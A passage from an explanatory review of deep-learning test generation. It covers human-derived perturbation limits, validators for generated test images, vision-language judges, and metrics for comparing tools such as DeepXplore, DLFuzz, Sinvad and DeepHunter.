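Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing formula that estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives a change. $\Delta_v$ measures the loss, from 0 for none to 1 for total. It is also 0 when a second formula classifies the change as invisible or when VIF indicates that the change improved the image.

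About 2,000 people took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a screen of noise, and the participant answered "car" or "not car". Hu and colleagues used eight kinds of change, each with 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged every picture. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers sorted the altered pictures by $\Delta_v$, smoothed the results and used a statistical test to find where accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals.

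| Change | Limit on $\Delta_v$, ImageNet | Limit on $\Delta_v$, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Red, green and blue shifts | 0.82 | not tested |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | not tested |

The limits for CIFAR-10's tiny images are much lower than those for ImageNet, so a tester cannot reuse a limit from one dataset on another. Most of the ImageNet limits are very high, probably because cars are easy to tell from other things. Someone who can recognise a car through heavy blur may be unable to name the model or read the number plate. The limits also hold only on average, so a distant car may disappear well before $\Delta_v$ reaches 0.98, which would make the original label wrong for that image.

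Hu and colleagues used the limits to require that a network be at least as accurate on pictures changed within the limit as on the originals. None of 13 networks met this requirement with 95% confidence, but some shortfalls were tiny. With Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.1%. The larger shortfalls were on CIFAR-10, where one network's accuracy fell by eight percentage points when the contrast changed.

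*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 7,718 people sorted pictures altered by 14 kinds of corruption into 16 categories. Their accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply after a turning point, so a limit based on human vision is not just an arbitrary cutoff. The study also divided the range of $\Delta_v$ into 40 intervals and counted an interval as covered if it contained at least 20 test pictures. ImageNet-C's five preset strengths covered only 33% of the range for motion blur and 59% for brightness. A tester who relies on those presets can miss failures at strengths between or outside them.

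Measuring human accuracy for every corruption takes a long time, but Shen and colleagues found that one set of human results can serve for a group of similar corruptions. Four kinds of noise affected people in statistically indistinguishable ways, and so did five kinds of blur. To find such groups, they suggest showing people pictures and asking whether the same corruption produced them. If the answers are no better than guesses, the corruptions are similar enough to group. This check took about five minutes, compared with five and a half hours for a full experiment. Each network must still be tested on every corruption separately, since most of the networks performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise.

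$\Delta_v$ does not work for rotations and other geometric changes, because VIF compares the two pictures position by position.

### Apps, documents and sentences

For inputs other than images, a distance limit is often less useful than a list of permitted changes. The Android malware detectors that Pei and colleagues tested with DeepXplore read an app as a list of up to 545,333 yes-or-no features. Removing one permission is the smallest possible change to that list, but it could stop the app from working and make it harmless, so DeepXplore only adds entries to the app's manifest. In one example, it disguised a malicious app by adding a Bluetooth entry and the names of two components.

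The PDF detectors use 135 features, many of them counts. An altered file must still follow the PDF specification so that PDF software can open it, and Pei and colleagues take their restrictions on each feature from earlier research on PDF malware. In one of their examples, the recorded size rose from 1 to 34, the number of actions from 0 to 21 and the number of end-of-object markers from 1 to 20. These features depend on one another because new content needs objects to hold it and makes the file larger. Restricting each feature separately can therefore allow a combination that no real file has. The safest check is to build a file with the new counts, open it and confirm that it still behaves maliciously.

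For text, the natural counterpart to $L_0$ is the number of characters or words that the tester inserts, deletes or replaces. This count tracks meaning no better than $L_0$ does for images. A single edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence, such as deleting "not" from "the film was not good" or changing "now" to "not" in "the brakes are now safe". Replacing words with synonyms avoids some of these errors but causes others. A thesaurus may list "jogs" as a synonym for "runs", but the substitution turns "she runs a company" into nonsense. Replacing "apple" with "fruit" in "an apple" breaks the grammar.

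Changes of meaning like these caused some of the false alarms that Terragni's group found in its tests of language models. Tramèr and colleagues mention research in which people deliberately changed the meaning of documents with as few edits as possible. A tester can do the same to find the smallest edit that changes the correct answer, and then forbid edits of that kind. This would mean protecting negations and words such as "hardly" in sentiment analysis, and names, dates and numbers in questions about facts.

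### Setting a limit with a small pilot

A tester can set a limit for a new collection of pictures using about two and a half hours of other people's time in total. The sizes below are a reasonable minimum for one kind of change.

1. Choose five strengths, from barely visible to clearly too strong, and measure each from the seed. Pick 60 seeds at random and make one altered copy at each strength. With the originals, this gives 360 pictures.
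2. Recruit 30 people and show each of them one version of every seed, so that nobody can recognise a damaged picture from having seen a better copy. Five people will then see each picture. Add a few very easy pictures to identify participants who are not paying attention.
3. Offer all the labels and a "cannot tell" option, and let people look for as long as they need. A brief flash makes for a fair comparison with a network, but the aim here is to find out whether the picture still has a correct label.
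4. Count the label as preserved if at least four of the five people choose it. If an original fails this test, replace that seed, since it was unclear from the start.
5. Set the limit at the highest strength where all 60 pictures keep their labels, provided that they also do so at every lower strength. With no losses among 60 pictures, the true rate of loss is probably below 5%. With one loss, it is probably below 8%.
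6. Run the search with this limit, always measuring from the seed, and ask people to label 60 of the failures it finds. If more than one or two have lost their labels, lower the limit and repeat this step.

The last step is essential for gradient searches. The first five steps measure what happens to typical altered pictures, but a search finds unusual ones, and it can easily change the network's answer by turning the picture into a picture of something else.

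## Checking whether the altered inputs are still valid

A tester can look at every picture in a small batch. *Improving Testing of Deep-learning Systems*, for example, describes a manual inspection that removed unidentifiable images from a generated test set. But a search can produce tens of thousands of failures, more than anyone wants to inspect, so researchers have built validators, programs that decide which altered inputs to keep. The older validators check only whether an input resembles the training data.

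### Rebuilding an image from a summary

Most of these validators use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder summarises an image as a short list of numbers, its position in a latent space, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that list. For each latent coordinate $j$, the encoder outputs a mean $m_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$. The program draws a random value from that normal distribution and gives it to the decoder. In its simplest form, training minimises

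$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m_j^2 + s_j^2 - 1 - \ln s_j^2\right),$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt image. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is zero when every coordinate follows a standard normal distribution and grows as the coordinates depart from it, which keeps the latent space compact and smooth.

The tester trains the VAE on the images used to train the network under test. The VAE compresses each image into a much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot copy arbitrary pictures. It learns patterns that recur in the training images and rebuilds other patterns badly. A VAE trained on digits will probably turn a picture of a shoe into a digit-like smear, and the reconstruction error will be large. The validator rejects any image whose error is above a threshold.

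### Two ways to set the threshold

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, set the threshold with a contrasting dataset. Their method is known as Distribution-Aware Input Validation (DAIV). Its decoder outputs a mean $\hat\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma_i$ for each pixel, and the validator scores an image by how probable its actual pixel values are. With normal distributions, the logarithm of that probability is

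$$R(x) = -\sum_i \left[\frac{(x_i - \hat\mu_i)^2}{2\hat\sigma_i^2} + \ln \hat\sigma_i\right] + \text{constant}.$$

A high score means that the image looks familiar. To choose the threshold, Dola and colleagues scored ordinary images along with images of the same size from unrelated categories. They used pictures of clothing for MNIST, and the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 for SVHN, a collection of small colour photographs of house-number digits. They then picked the threshold with the best F-measure, which combines both kinds of error and equals 1 for perfect separation. The best F-measure was 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN.

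These scores are less reassuring than they look, because telling digits from clothing is easy. An altered digit is much more like an ordinary digit than a shirt is, and the F-measure does not show how well the threshold handles altered digits. The choice of contrasting dataset also matters, because a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 may assign higher probability to house numbers than to the kinds of picture it was trained on. Dola and colleagues chose MNIST and SVHN partly because models trained on them don't have this problem.

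SelfOracle, which began as an anomaly detector for self-driving cars, needs no contrasting dataset. Its decoder returns an ordinary image, and the tester measures the reconstruction error $e$ for every training image. The tester then fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to these errors and chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$. If $g$ is the fitted curve, the threshold $\theta$ satisfies

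$$\int_\theta^\infty g(e)\,de = \alpha.$$

Riccio and Tonella set $\alpha$ to 0.0001, so the validator should reject about one ordinary image in 10,000. This setting does not determine how many invalid images it accepts. The threshold also depends heavily on how well the curve fits the tail, because only about six of MNIST's 60,000 training digits should lie beyond the threshold. A small misfit there could move it a long way.

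### Dola, Dwyer and Soffa: 42% of tests rejected

Dola and colleagues used DAIV to check tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. DeepConcolic combines ordinary runs of the network with symbolic reasoning about which inputs would activate a neuron. They tested four MNIST networks and four SVHN networks. They gave DeepXplore and DLFuzz 500 random seeds each per dataset, and ran DeepConcolic from a single seed for up to 12 hours.

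On average, DAIV rejected 42% of the tests as out-of-distribution. Dola and colleagues call these tests invalid, but no person looked at the images to check.

The share of images that DAIV rejected varied widely around the average. On MNIST, it rejected more than 90% of the images that DeepXplore made with its rectangle rule and fewer than 1% of those with many small dark patches. The patches probably changed little because most of an MNIST image is already black. On SVHN, where the patches are visible, DAIV rejected far more of the patched images. With the lighting rule, the rate was 94% for one MNIST network, 63% for another and below 1% for the other two. DeepXplore changes an image until the networks disagree, so the size of the change depends on both the networks and the rule. For DLFuzz, the rate was between 36% and 46% on three MNIST networks, below 1% on the fourth and between 9%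 and 20% on the SVHN networks. DAIV rejected everything that DeepConcolic produced.

Dola and colleagues then repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and so gives the probability of a whole image directly. It separated digits from clothing as well as the VAE did, with an F-measure of 0.99. Yet it rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST images, including those for the network where the VAE had rejected fewer than 1%. On SVHN it rejected more than 60% of DLFuzz's images. It rejected a smaller share of DeepXplore's images than the VAE did. Two validators that both separate digits from clothing almost perfectly can therefore give opposite results on altered digits, and the 42% depends on the choice of validator as much as on the tools.

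### Coverage from rejected tests

Ordinary software usually rejects invalid inputs before they reach the main program, so they add nothing to the main program's test coverage. But in a neural network, a meaningless image activates many of the same neurons as an image of a digit.

Dola and colleagues compared the coverage of accepted and rejected tests, using neuron coverage and three finer measures. Eight networks, three tools and four measures gave 96 comparisons. In 72% of them, the rejected tests achieved at least as much coverage as the accepted ones. In a quarter of the comparisons, adding the rejected tests raised total coverage by more than 10%.

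The 72% includes 32 comparisons for DeepConcolic, which the rejected tests won by default because it had no accepted tests. In the other 64, according to the detailed results, the rejected tests matched or beat the accepted ones 38 times, or 59%. They did so in 27 of 32 comparisons for DeepXplore but only 11 of 32 for DLFuzz, and five of those 11 were ties at zero. The accepted and rejected groups also differed in size, and a larger group has more chances to activate a neuron.

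In one example with sets of equal size, Dola and colleagues took the first 100 images that passed their validity check and the first 100 that failed it, all made by DeepXplore for LeNet-1, a network with 52 neurons. The valid images covered 36 neurons, the invalid ones covered 35, and together they covered 42. A tester who looked only at coverage would prefer the combined set, although half of its images had failed the validity check.

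### Making validity part of the search

A tester can also use the validator during the search. Dola and colleagues added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective:

$$obj(x) = obj_{\text{DeepXplore}}(x) + \lambda\, p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the VAE gives to the image and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The gradient then pushes the image towards failure and towards familiarity at once. The tool saves an image only if the networks disagree and $p(x)$ is above the threshold.

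With 200 seeds from each dataset and at most 30 rounds per seed, the new objective produced 5.6 times as many accepted tests on MNIST as ordinary DeepXplore followed by the same filter, and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

The same VAE guided the search and evaluated the results, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The search can also exploit the VAE's mistakes, as it can with LPIPS. The experiment shows that the method can keep images close to the training data as measured by this VAE, but not that people could label more of them.

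### What people saw

Riccio and Tonella asked people whether the altered inputs were still valid. They ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz, two generative tools (Sinvad and Feature Perturbations), and the curve-based DeepJanus. They adapted DeepXplore to look for errors in a single network instead of disagreements among several.

Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all from seeds showing the digit 5. For ImageNet, each tool except DeepJanus produced 20 images, all from pictures of pizza. Riccio and Tonella left DeepJanus out of the ImageNet test because they found no good way to describe photographs as curves.

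The 220 assessors, recruited through Mechanical Turk, completed 110 surveys, each with one very easy picture to catch careless answers. Two assessors judged each image. For digits, they could choose any of the ten digits or say that the picture was not a digit. For ImageNet, they could choose pizza, the label the network had given, another real-world object, or no real-world object. Riccio and Tonella discarded images if the two assessors disagreed about their validity.

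| Dataset and tool | DAIV passed | SelfOracle passed | People passed | Two people agreed | Kept the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 93% | 92% |
| MNIST, DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST, Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 58% |
| MNIST, Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 94% | 54% |
| MNIST, DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 93% |
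| SVHN, DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 68% | 79% |
| SVHN, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 73% | 50% |
| SVHN, Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 74% | 9% |
| SVHN, Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 75% | 46% |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 76% | 9% |
| ImageNet, DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 94% |
| ImageNet, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNet, Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 60% | 50% | 83% |
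| ImageNet, Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The "people passed" column covers only images on which the two people agreed, and the last column covers only images that both accepted. Riccio and Tonella report that, on average, people accepted 88% of the images as valid, and 69% of those kept their labels.

The exclusions make the tools look better in the table than they were. Of DLFuzz's 100 SVHN images, two people agreed about 73, accepted 70 as valid and gave the seed's label to 35, so only 35 were confirmed errors of the network. DeepXplore had 41 confirmed errors on SVHN. On MNIST, DLFuzz had 98 and DeepXplore had 69.

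DLFuzz's result on SVHN is surprising because its changes are usually too slight to turn one digit into another. But SVHN images are blurry and often include parts of neighbouring digits, so people might misread the unaltered seeds just as often. The assessors labelled only the generated images, so there is no way to tell how many labels were already doubtful before DLFuzz changed anything.

The generative tools fail differently. People accepted 90% of Sinvad's house numbers (SVHN), but only 9% of the accepted ones were still 5s. Most were convincing pictures of other digits, which the network may well have classified correctly. On ImageNet, people often could not make out an object in Sinvad's pictures, and Feature Perturbations did much better. Riccio and Tonella attribute this to a restriction, which Sinvad lacks, that keeps the generative network's internal values within the range seen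 in training. DeepJanus worked well on MNIST, where curves describe the digits accurately. On SVHN it produced black-and-white outlines, few of which were still recognizable as 5s.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) later found similar problems with newer generators. The study used 364 human assessors to compare VAEs, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models. With the larger of two step sizes, a diffusion model produced 95 misclassified images of house numbers. The assessors accepted 22 as valid, and only four of those kept their labels. For pizza, they accepted all 73 misclassified images, and 63 kept their labels. The study left out validators such as DAIV and SelfOracle because they check only whether an input resembles the training data, not whether its label has changed.

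Riccio and Tonella's ImageNet figures are the least certain. Even when people accept 20 images out of 20, the true share of invalid images could still be as high as 14%. All the results depend on the seed class. One short stroke can turn a 5 into a 6, while few ImageNet classes resemble pizza.

### Why the validators and the people disagreed

The two validators did especially badly on DeepXplore's MNIST images. People agreed with one another on 93 of these images, accepting 75 as valid and rejecting 18. Both validators passed all 18 that people rejected. Of the 75 that people accepted, DAIV rejected 65 and SelfOracle rejected 60.

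Most of the wrongly rejected digits had grey backgrounds, which the VAE rebuilds badly because the MNIST training images have none. The wrongly accepted images are harder to explain. Riccio and Tonella mention that DeepXplore's lighting rule turned some seeds almost completely white or black. The VAE would easily rebuild a nearly black image, since most of every MNIST image is black, and this may be why some of the invalid images were accepted.

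DAIV also rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits on which people agreed, while SelfOracle accepted all 99. (This conflicts with the 85% in the table, which comes from the same paper.) The difference between the two may come from their formulas. Suppose DAIV's decoder expects a background pixel to be 0, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A grey value of 0.1 is then five standard deviations away and lowers $R$ by 12.5. If 600 background pixels have this value, $R$ falls by 7,500. SelfOracle's squared error rises by only 0.01 per pixel, or 6 in total, the same as if six pixels were completely wrong.

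On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including six that people rejected. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it can reconstruct almost anything. DAIV's contrasting dataset for ImageNet was celebrity faces, and the VAE reconstructed many of them well, so no threshold could separate the two datasets.

The validators DAIV and SelfOracle agreed with people 75% and 82% of the time. Riccio and Tonella describe this as a good match for human judgement, but people accepted 88% of the images on average, so a program that accepted every image would have agreed with them more often than either validator did.

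The validators did worse at their main task, catching bad images. Across the three datasets, people rejected 95 images, 30 of which were DeepJanus's house numbers. SelfOracle rejected all but one of DeepJanus's house numbers, including 29 of those 30 and 46 that people accepted. It caught none of the other 65 bad images. DAIV rejected all of DeepJanus's house numbers and caught only 10 of the other 65.

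Neither validator checks labels, and better thresholds would not change that, because a convincing picture of the wrong digit still resembles the training data.

### Validators trained on people's judgements

It makes sense to train a validator on people's answers if it is meant to predict what people will accept. In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) did this with Riccio and Tonella's images and labels, adding enough new ImageNet images to bring that set to 480. They took VGG16, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, and replaced its final layers with new ones that output "valid" or "invalid". They trained only the new layers, so the validator could use the visual features VGG16 had already learned. They used 70% of the images for training and the other 30% for testing.

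They compared DeepNaqqal with DAIV, SelfOracle and DeepSVDD. DeepSVDD draws a sphere around the training images in a space of learned features and rejects any image that falls outside it. They also asked three vision-language models whether each image was valid. The table gives the share of images on which each validator agreed with people. The last row is calculated from Riccio and Tonella's counts.

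| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| Passing every image | about 96% | about 81% | unknown |

On MNIST and SVHN, DeepNaqqal is the only validator that does better than accepting every image as valid, and only by about two points on MNIST and five on SVHN. It is much more useful when many images are invalid. People had rejected about 19% of DeepXplore's MNIST images. On this set, a version of DeepNaqqal trained on DeepXplore's images agreed with people 98% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.1, 15% for SelfOracle and 10% for DAIV. The test set for this comparison had fewer than 30 images, though Maryam and colleagues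 repeated the experiment seven times.

DeepNaqqal also reportedly works on images from tools left out of its training. But all the digit images started as 5s and all the photographs as pictures of pizza, so a tester working with other classes would need to check it again. DeepNaqqal predicts only whether an image is valid, so it would still accept a 5 altered into a convincing 6.

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) presents HiL-TV, a tool that keeps people involved throughout validation. It compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, including SSIM, VIF and a VAE's reconstruction error. A small classifier, such as a random forest, learns from an initial set of human labels how to combine these measures.

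The tool then accepts each verdict in which the classifier's confidence is above a chosen level. When no confident verdicts remain, it picks some of the undecided images at random for a person to label, then retrains the classifier. It repeats these steps until every image has a verdict. This is a form of active learning, which uses people's time mainly on cases the program cannot settle.

Ghobari and colleagues tried it with SmartInside AI, a company that looks for faults in photographs of power-grid equipment. The company had 847 pictures from South Korea and wanted to know how well its system would perform in Canadian weather. It used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow at three strengths, producing 7,623 altered pictures. Some showed a complete white-out, and others had snowflakes in implausible places.

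Two trained labellers looked for missing equipment, heavy distortion, unnatural lighting and invented objects. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. After the researchers discarded the disputed pictures, company experts checked whether the rest still showed the same defects, since a picture of a cracked insulator is useless for testing if the crack has disappeared. Only 54% of the remaining 6,493 pictures were valid and realistic and kept their original labels.

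On the company's pictures, HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of them, and 99% when people labelled 43%. On CIFAR-10 pictures from the experiment by Hu and colleagues, people had to label 48.8% and 82.1% to reach the same accuracies. These figures automatically count every picture that people labelled as correct. Excluding those pictures lowers the 96% to about 95% for the company's pictures and 92% for CIFAR-10.

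With the same number of human labels, combining several measures raised average accuracy by 4.6% over a threshold on VIF alone and by 15% over a threshold on the VAE's error. The active-learning loop, in which people label pictures in rounds, added another 7.5%. Among the settings, the type of classifier and the confidence level mattered most, while the size of the starting set and the number of pictures labelled in each round mattered little.

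### Vision-language models as judges

Maryam and colleagues gave the vision-language models they tested only the altered image and a description of what counted as valid. A judge's task is easier if it is also given the seed and its correct answer, because it then only has to decide whether that answer is still correct for the altered input.

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses a judge in this way to test models that answer questions about pictures. The tool alters the picture with a generative network, rewords the text, or does both. The judge is Llama-4-Maverick, which belongs to a different family from all the models under test. It first receives the seed, the seed's answer and the altered input, and decides whether the answer is preserved, the answer is changed or the input is invalid, or it abstains. It receives the tested model's output only afterwards, in a separate call, and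 decides whether that output is wrong. The calls are separate because a plausible wrong answer could influence the judge's assessment of the right one.

In the main experiment, VLTest found 148,314 inputs on which a model's answer no longer matched the reference. The judge confirmed 81.7% of these as failures. In 14.8% of cases, the alteration had changed the correct answer, in 2.1% the input was invalid or the judge abstained, and in 1.4% the model had given a correct answer in different words. These inputs had already passed automatic filters meant to remove inputs whose meaning had changed. In a smaller experiment without the filters, the judge confirmed only 71.8%.

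Nine graduate students then labelled samples of the results without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of VLTest's reported failures, depending on the task and the type of failure, and with 85% to 95% of the rejections they checked. If about 90% of the judge's confirmations and 90% of its rejections are correct, real failures made up roughly 75% of the original mismatches and 90% of those it confirmed. The samples were small, and the margin of error for the 94.6% figure runs from 82% to 99%.

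Duan and colleagues also calculated that counting every mismatch as a failure would overstate the number of failures by 9% to 16% for altered pictures, 15% to 30% for altered text and 20% to 33% when both changed. In 8.3% of the mismatches with two changes, each change preserved the answer on its own but the combination did not. The same can happen when a fuzzer blurs an image and then darkens it, so the validator should check the final image even if each step has passed separately.

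### A checking procedure

A tester can combine human labels with automatic measures. Suppose a search has produced 10,000 failures from 1,000 seeds.

1. Pick 300 failures at random, with no more than one from any seed. Ask two people to label each picture, and a third if they disagree. Offer all the labels as well as "none of these" and "cannot tell", and hide the seed's label and the network's answer. Ask other people to label the 300 unaltered seeds in the same way.
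2. Count a failure as usable if people give the original label to both the seed and the altered picture. If they misread more than a few of the seeds, have people check all 1,000 and discard the unclear ones with all their failures.
3. Compare each altered picture with its seed using several measures, such as VIF, LPIPS and the VAE's reconstruction error. Add the verdict of a vision-language model that sees the seed, its label and the altered picture. Train a random forest on the 300 human verdicts to predict from these whether a failure is usable.
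4. Test the random forest on labelled pictures that it did not train on, rotating them so that each of the 300 is tested once. Count how many unusable pictures it catches and how many usable ones it rejects. If it catches few, a high overall accuracy is worthless, and the tester should tighten the limits on the search or rely on people instead.
5. Run the random forest on the remaining failures and keep only verdicts with at least 95% confidence. Ask people to label 100 of the undecided pictures, retrain and repeat until the labelling budget runs out. Discard any pictures that are still undecided.
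6. Ask new people to label 100 of the accepted failures, again from different seeds. Suppose the procedure has accepted 8,000 failures and 92 of the 100 prove usable. The best estimate is then 7,360 real failures, with a plausible range of about 6,800 to 7,700. If the search used several kinds of change, repeat this check for each, because one kind may account for most of the bad pictures.

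## Measuring what a set of altered inputs has tested

After removing the invalid pictures, a tester may still have thousands of real failures. The total is a poor guide to how much of the network's behaviour the tests have examined, since a tool can reach 5,000 failures by altering 5,000 photographs once each or five photographs a thousand times each. Some researchers have tried counting failures differently, and others have tried measuring the variety of the inputs or of the neurons they activate.

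### Two failure rates

Mzoughi and colleagues report two rates that are easy to confuse:

$$\text{seed rate} = \frac{\text{seeds with at least one failing copy}}{\text{all seeds}}, \qquad \text{input rate} = \frac{\text{generated inputs that fail}}{\text{all generated inputs}}.$$

The defect detection rate and the attack success rate are equal for a tool that makes exactly one altered copy of each seed, but DeepHunter makes many. On CIFAR-10, it found a failure for 72.04% of the seeds, while only 5.97% of the images it generated caused a failure.

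Repeated attempts alone can produce a gap of this size. If every altered image had an independent 5.97% chance of causing a failure, 20 copies per seed would produce at least one failure for about 71% of the seeds. In practice, the attempts are not independent, because some seeds are much easier to turn into failures than others. But extra attempts can still only raise the seed rate, so the rate means little without the number of attempts per seed.

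The input rate can mislead in the opposite direction, because a tool can raise it by repeatedly altering a few fragile seeds. On CIFAR-10, the generative tool Sinvad had an input rate of 80.2% and a seed rate of 52.3%, so at least 80.2% of its images must have come from about half of the seeds.

### Many failures with one cause

Neither rate measures how many different weaknesses a tool has found. In ordinary software, developers can often trace a hundred crashes to one faulty line. A network has no such line, so *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) groups similar failures and treats each group as one fault.

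They collected all the training and test images that a network got wrong and described each by its correct label, the network's wrong answer and 512 features from the classifier VGG16. One program compressed these descriptions into fewer dimensions, and another looked for dense clusters and set isolated images aside. For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, 3,575 mistakes yielded 177 clusters.

To check that a cluster corresponds to a fault, they added 85% of its images to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the other 15%. The original network had got all of these images wrong. Over the ten largest clusters, the retrained ResNet-20 got an average of 69% of the held-back images right, compared with 29.8% of the images in other clusters. The images in a cluster evidently have something in common, but it may only be their label. If a cluster contains mostly cats that the network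 mistook for dogs, retraining on it may only make the network more likely to answer "cat". Retraining on the same number of misclassified cats from outside the cluster would have tested this.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped unaltered images, but a tester can group altered ones in the same way. This would be particularly useful for tools such as Zhang and Sui's batch fuzzer, which can produce a huge number of errors from a few dozen seeds.

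### Four tools compared

Mzoughi and colleagues ran four tools on three datasets, each with its own classifier. DeepHunter makes random changes and keeps those that raise coverage. DeepFault identifies neurons whose activity is associated with wrong answers, then alters the image to activate them. AdvGAN trains a second network to produce a harmful perturbation in a single pass, and Sinvad searches the latent space of a VAE. For each dataset, the researchers used ten separate groups of 100 images that the classifier got right, and left the tools at their default settings.

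| Dataset and tool | Seed rate | Input rate | LPIPS | Average size of change | Spread of sizes | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepHunter | 71.4% | 38.2% | 0.45 | 2.50 | 0.64 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, DeepFault | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| MNIST, AdvGAN | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.12 | 3.83 | 0.52 | 15.6 |
| MNIST, Sinvad | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.29 | 9.41 | 1.45 | 57.6 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepHunter | 72.0% | 6.0% | 0.23 | 4.47 | 1.81 | 46.3 |
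| CIFAR-10, DeepFault | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.61 | 7.85 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, AdvGAN | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.29 | 5.34 | 0.72 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Sinvad | 52.3% | 80.2% | 0.56 | 28.75 | 4.93 | 87.0 |
| ImageNet, DeepHunter | 34.0% | 2.3% | 0.22 | 12.26 | 4.56 | 1,080 |
| ImageNet, DeepFault | 42.6% | 42.6% | 0.44 | 5.79 | 0.30 | 743 |
| ImageNet, AdvGAN | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.30 | 1.28 | 0.10 | 60 |
| ImageNet, Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | infinite | 0.00 | 540 |

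The size of a change is an $L_2$ distance, and the spread is its standard deviation.

No tool was best on all three datasets. DeepFault had the highest seed rate on CIFAR-10 but failed almost completely on MNIST. Mzoughi and colleagues suggest that its strategy does not suit such simple images. A plainer explanation is that its default settings barely changed the digits, since its average change on MNIST was about a twentieth of DeepHunter's.

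Sinvad has a 100% failure rate on ImageNet because its VAE could not represent such varied photographs, and the tool produced invalid images, including entirely black ones. A classifier that receives the same black image for every seed will give the same answer each time, and that answer will nearly always differ from the seed's label. If failure rate is the only measure, a tool therefore scores best by destroying the image.

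The times are rough, because Mzoughi and colleagues measured them on only ten seeds per dataset. They attribute Sinvad's slowness on the smaller datasets mainly to training its VAE, so its time per image should fall in a longer run. DeepHunter has no such one-time step. It took 18 minutes per image on ImageNet because it alters and checks each image many times.

### What the scores for naturalness and diversity measure

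Mzoughi and colleagues measure naturalness with LPIPS and count lower scores as more natural. By this measure, DeepHunter produced the most natural inputs of any tool on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the least natural on MNIST.

However, LPIPS only measures how far an image is from its seed. An exact copy scores zero, even if the seed was a poor picture. Another ordinary photograph of the same dog, taken from a different angle, would get a high score and count as unnatural. This puts generative tools at a disadvantage, because they are meant to move away from the seed. Sinvad's score of 0.56 on CIFAR-10 could reflect poor pictures, good pictures that look unlike their seeds, or a mix of the two.

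The figures also appear to be averages over every image a tool generated. On ImageNet, nearly 98% of DeepHunter's images caused no failure. If the images that did cause failures were more heavily altered, as seems likely, they were less natural than the average LPIPS of 0.22 suggests. A tester should calculate LPIPS on the failures alone.

Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that tools that find more failures generally produce less natural images. Their ImageNet results mostly fit this pattern, but on MNIST, AdvGAN had both the highest failure rate and the best LPIPS score.

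They measure diversity by the spread of perturbation sizes, which has little to do with variety of content. Suppose a tester darkens 100 copies of one photograph by 100 different amounts. The sizes vary widely, so the set counts as diverse, although it contains one scene and one kind of change. If another tester replaces the background in 100 different photographs and each change has the same $L_2$ size, the spread is zero. DeepHunter's comparatively large spread may come partly from its mixture of operators, since a slight rotation produces a much larger $L_2$ distance than a slight change in brightness.

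### The case for neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. It seems to measure tests by their effect on the network rather than by how the inputs look. Its supporters assume that a test set with higher coverage exercises more of the network's behaviour and is therefore more likely to reveal faults.

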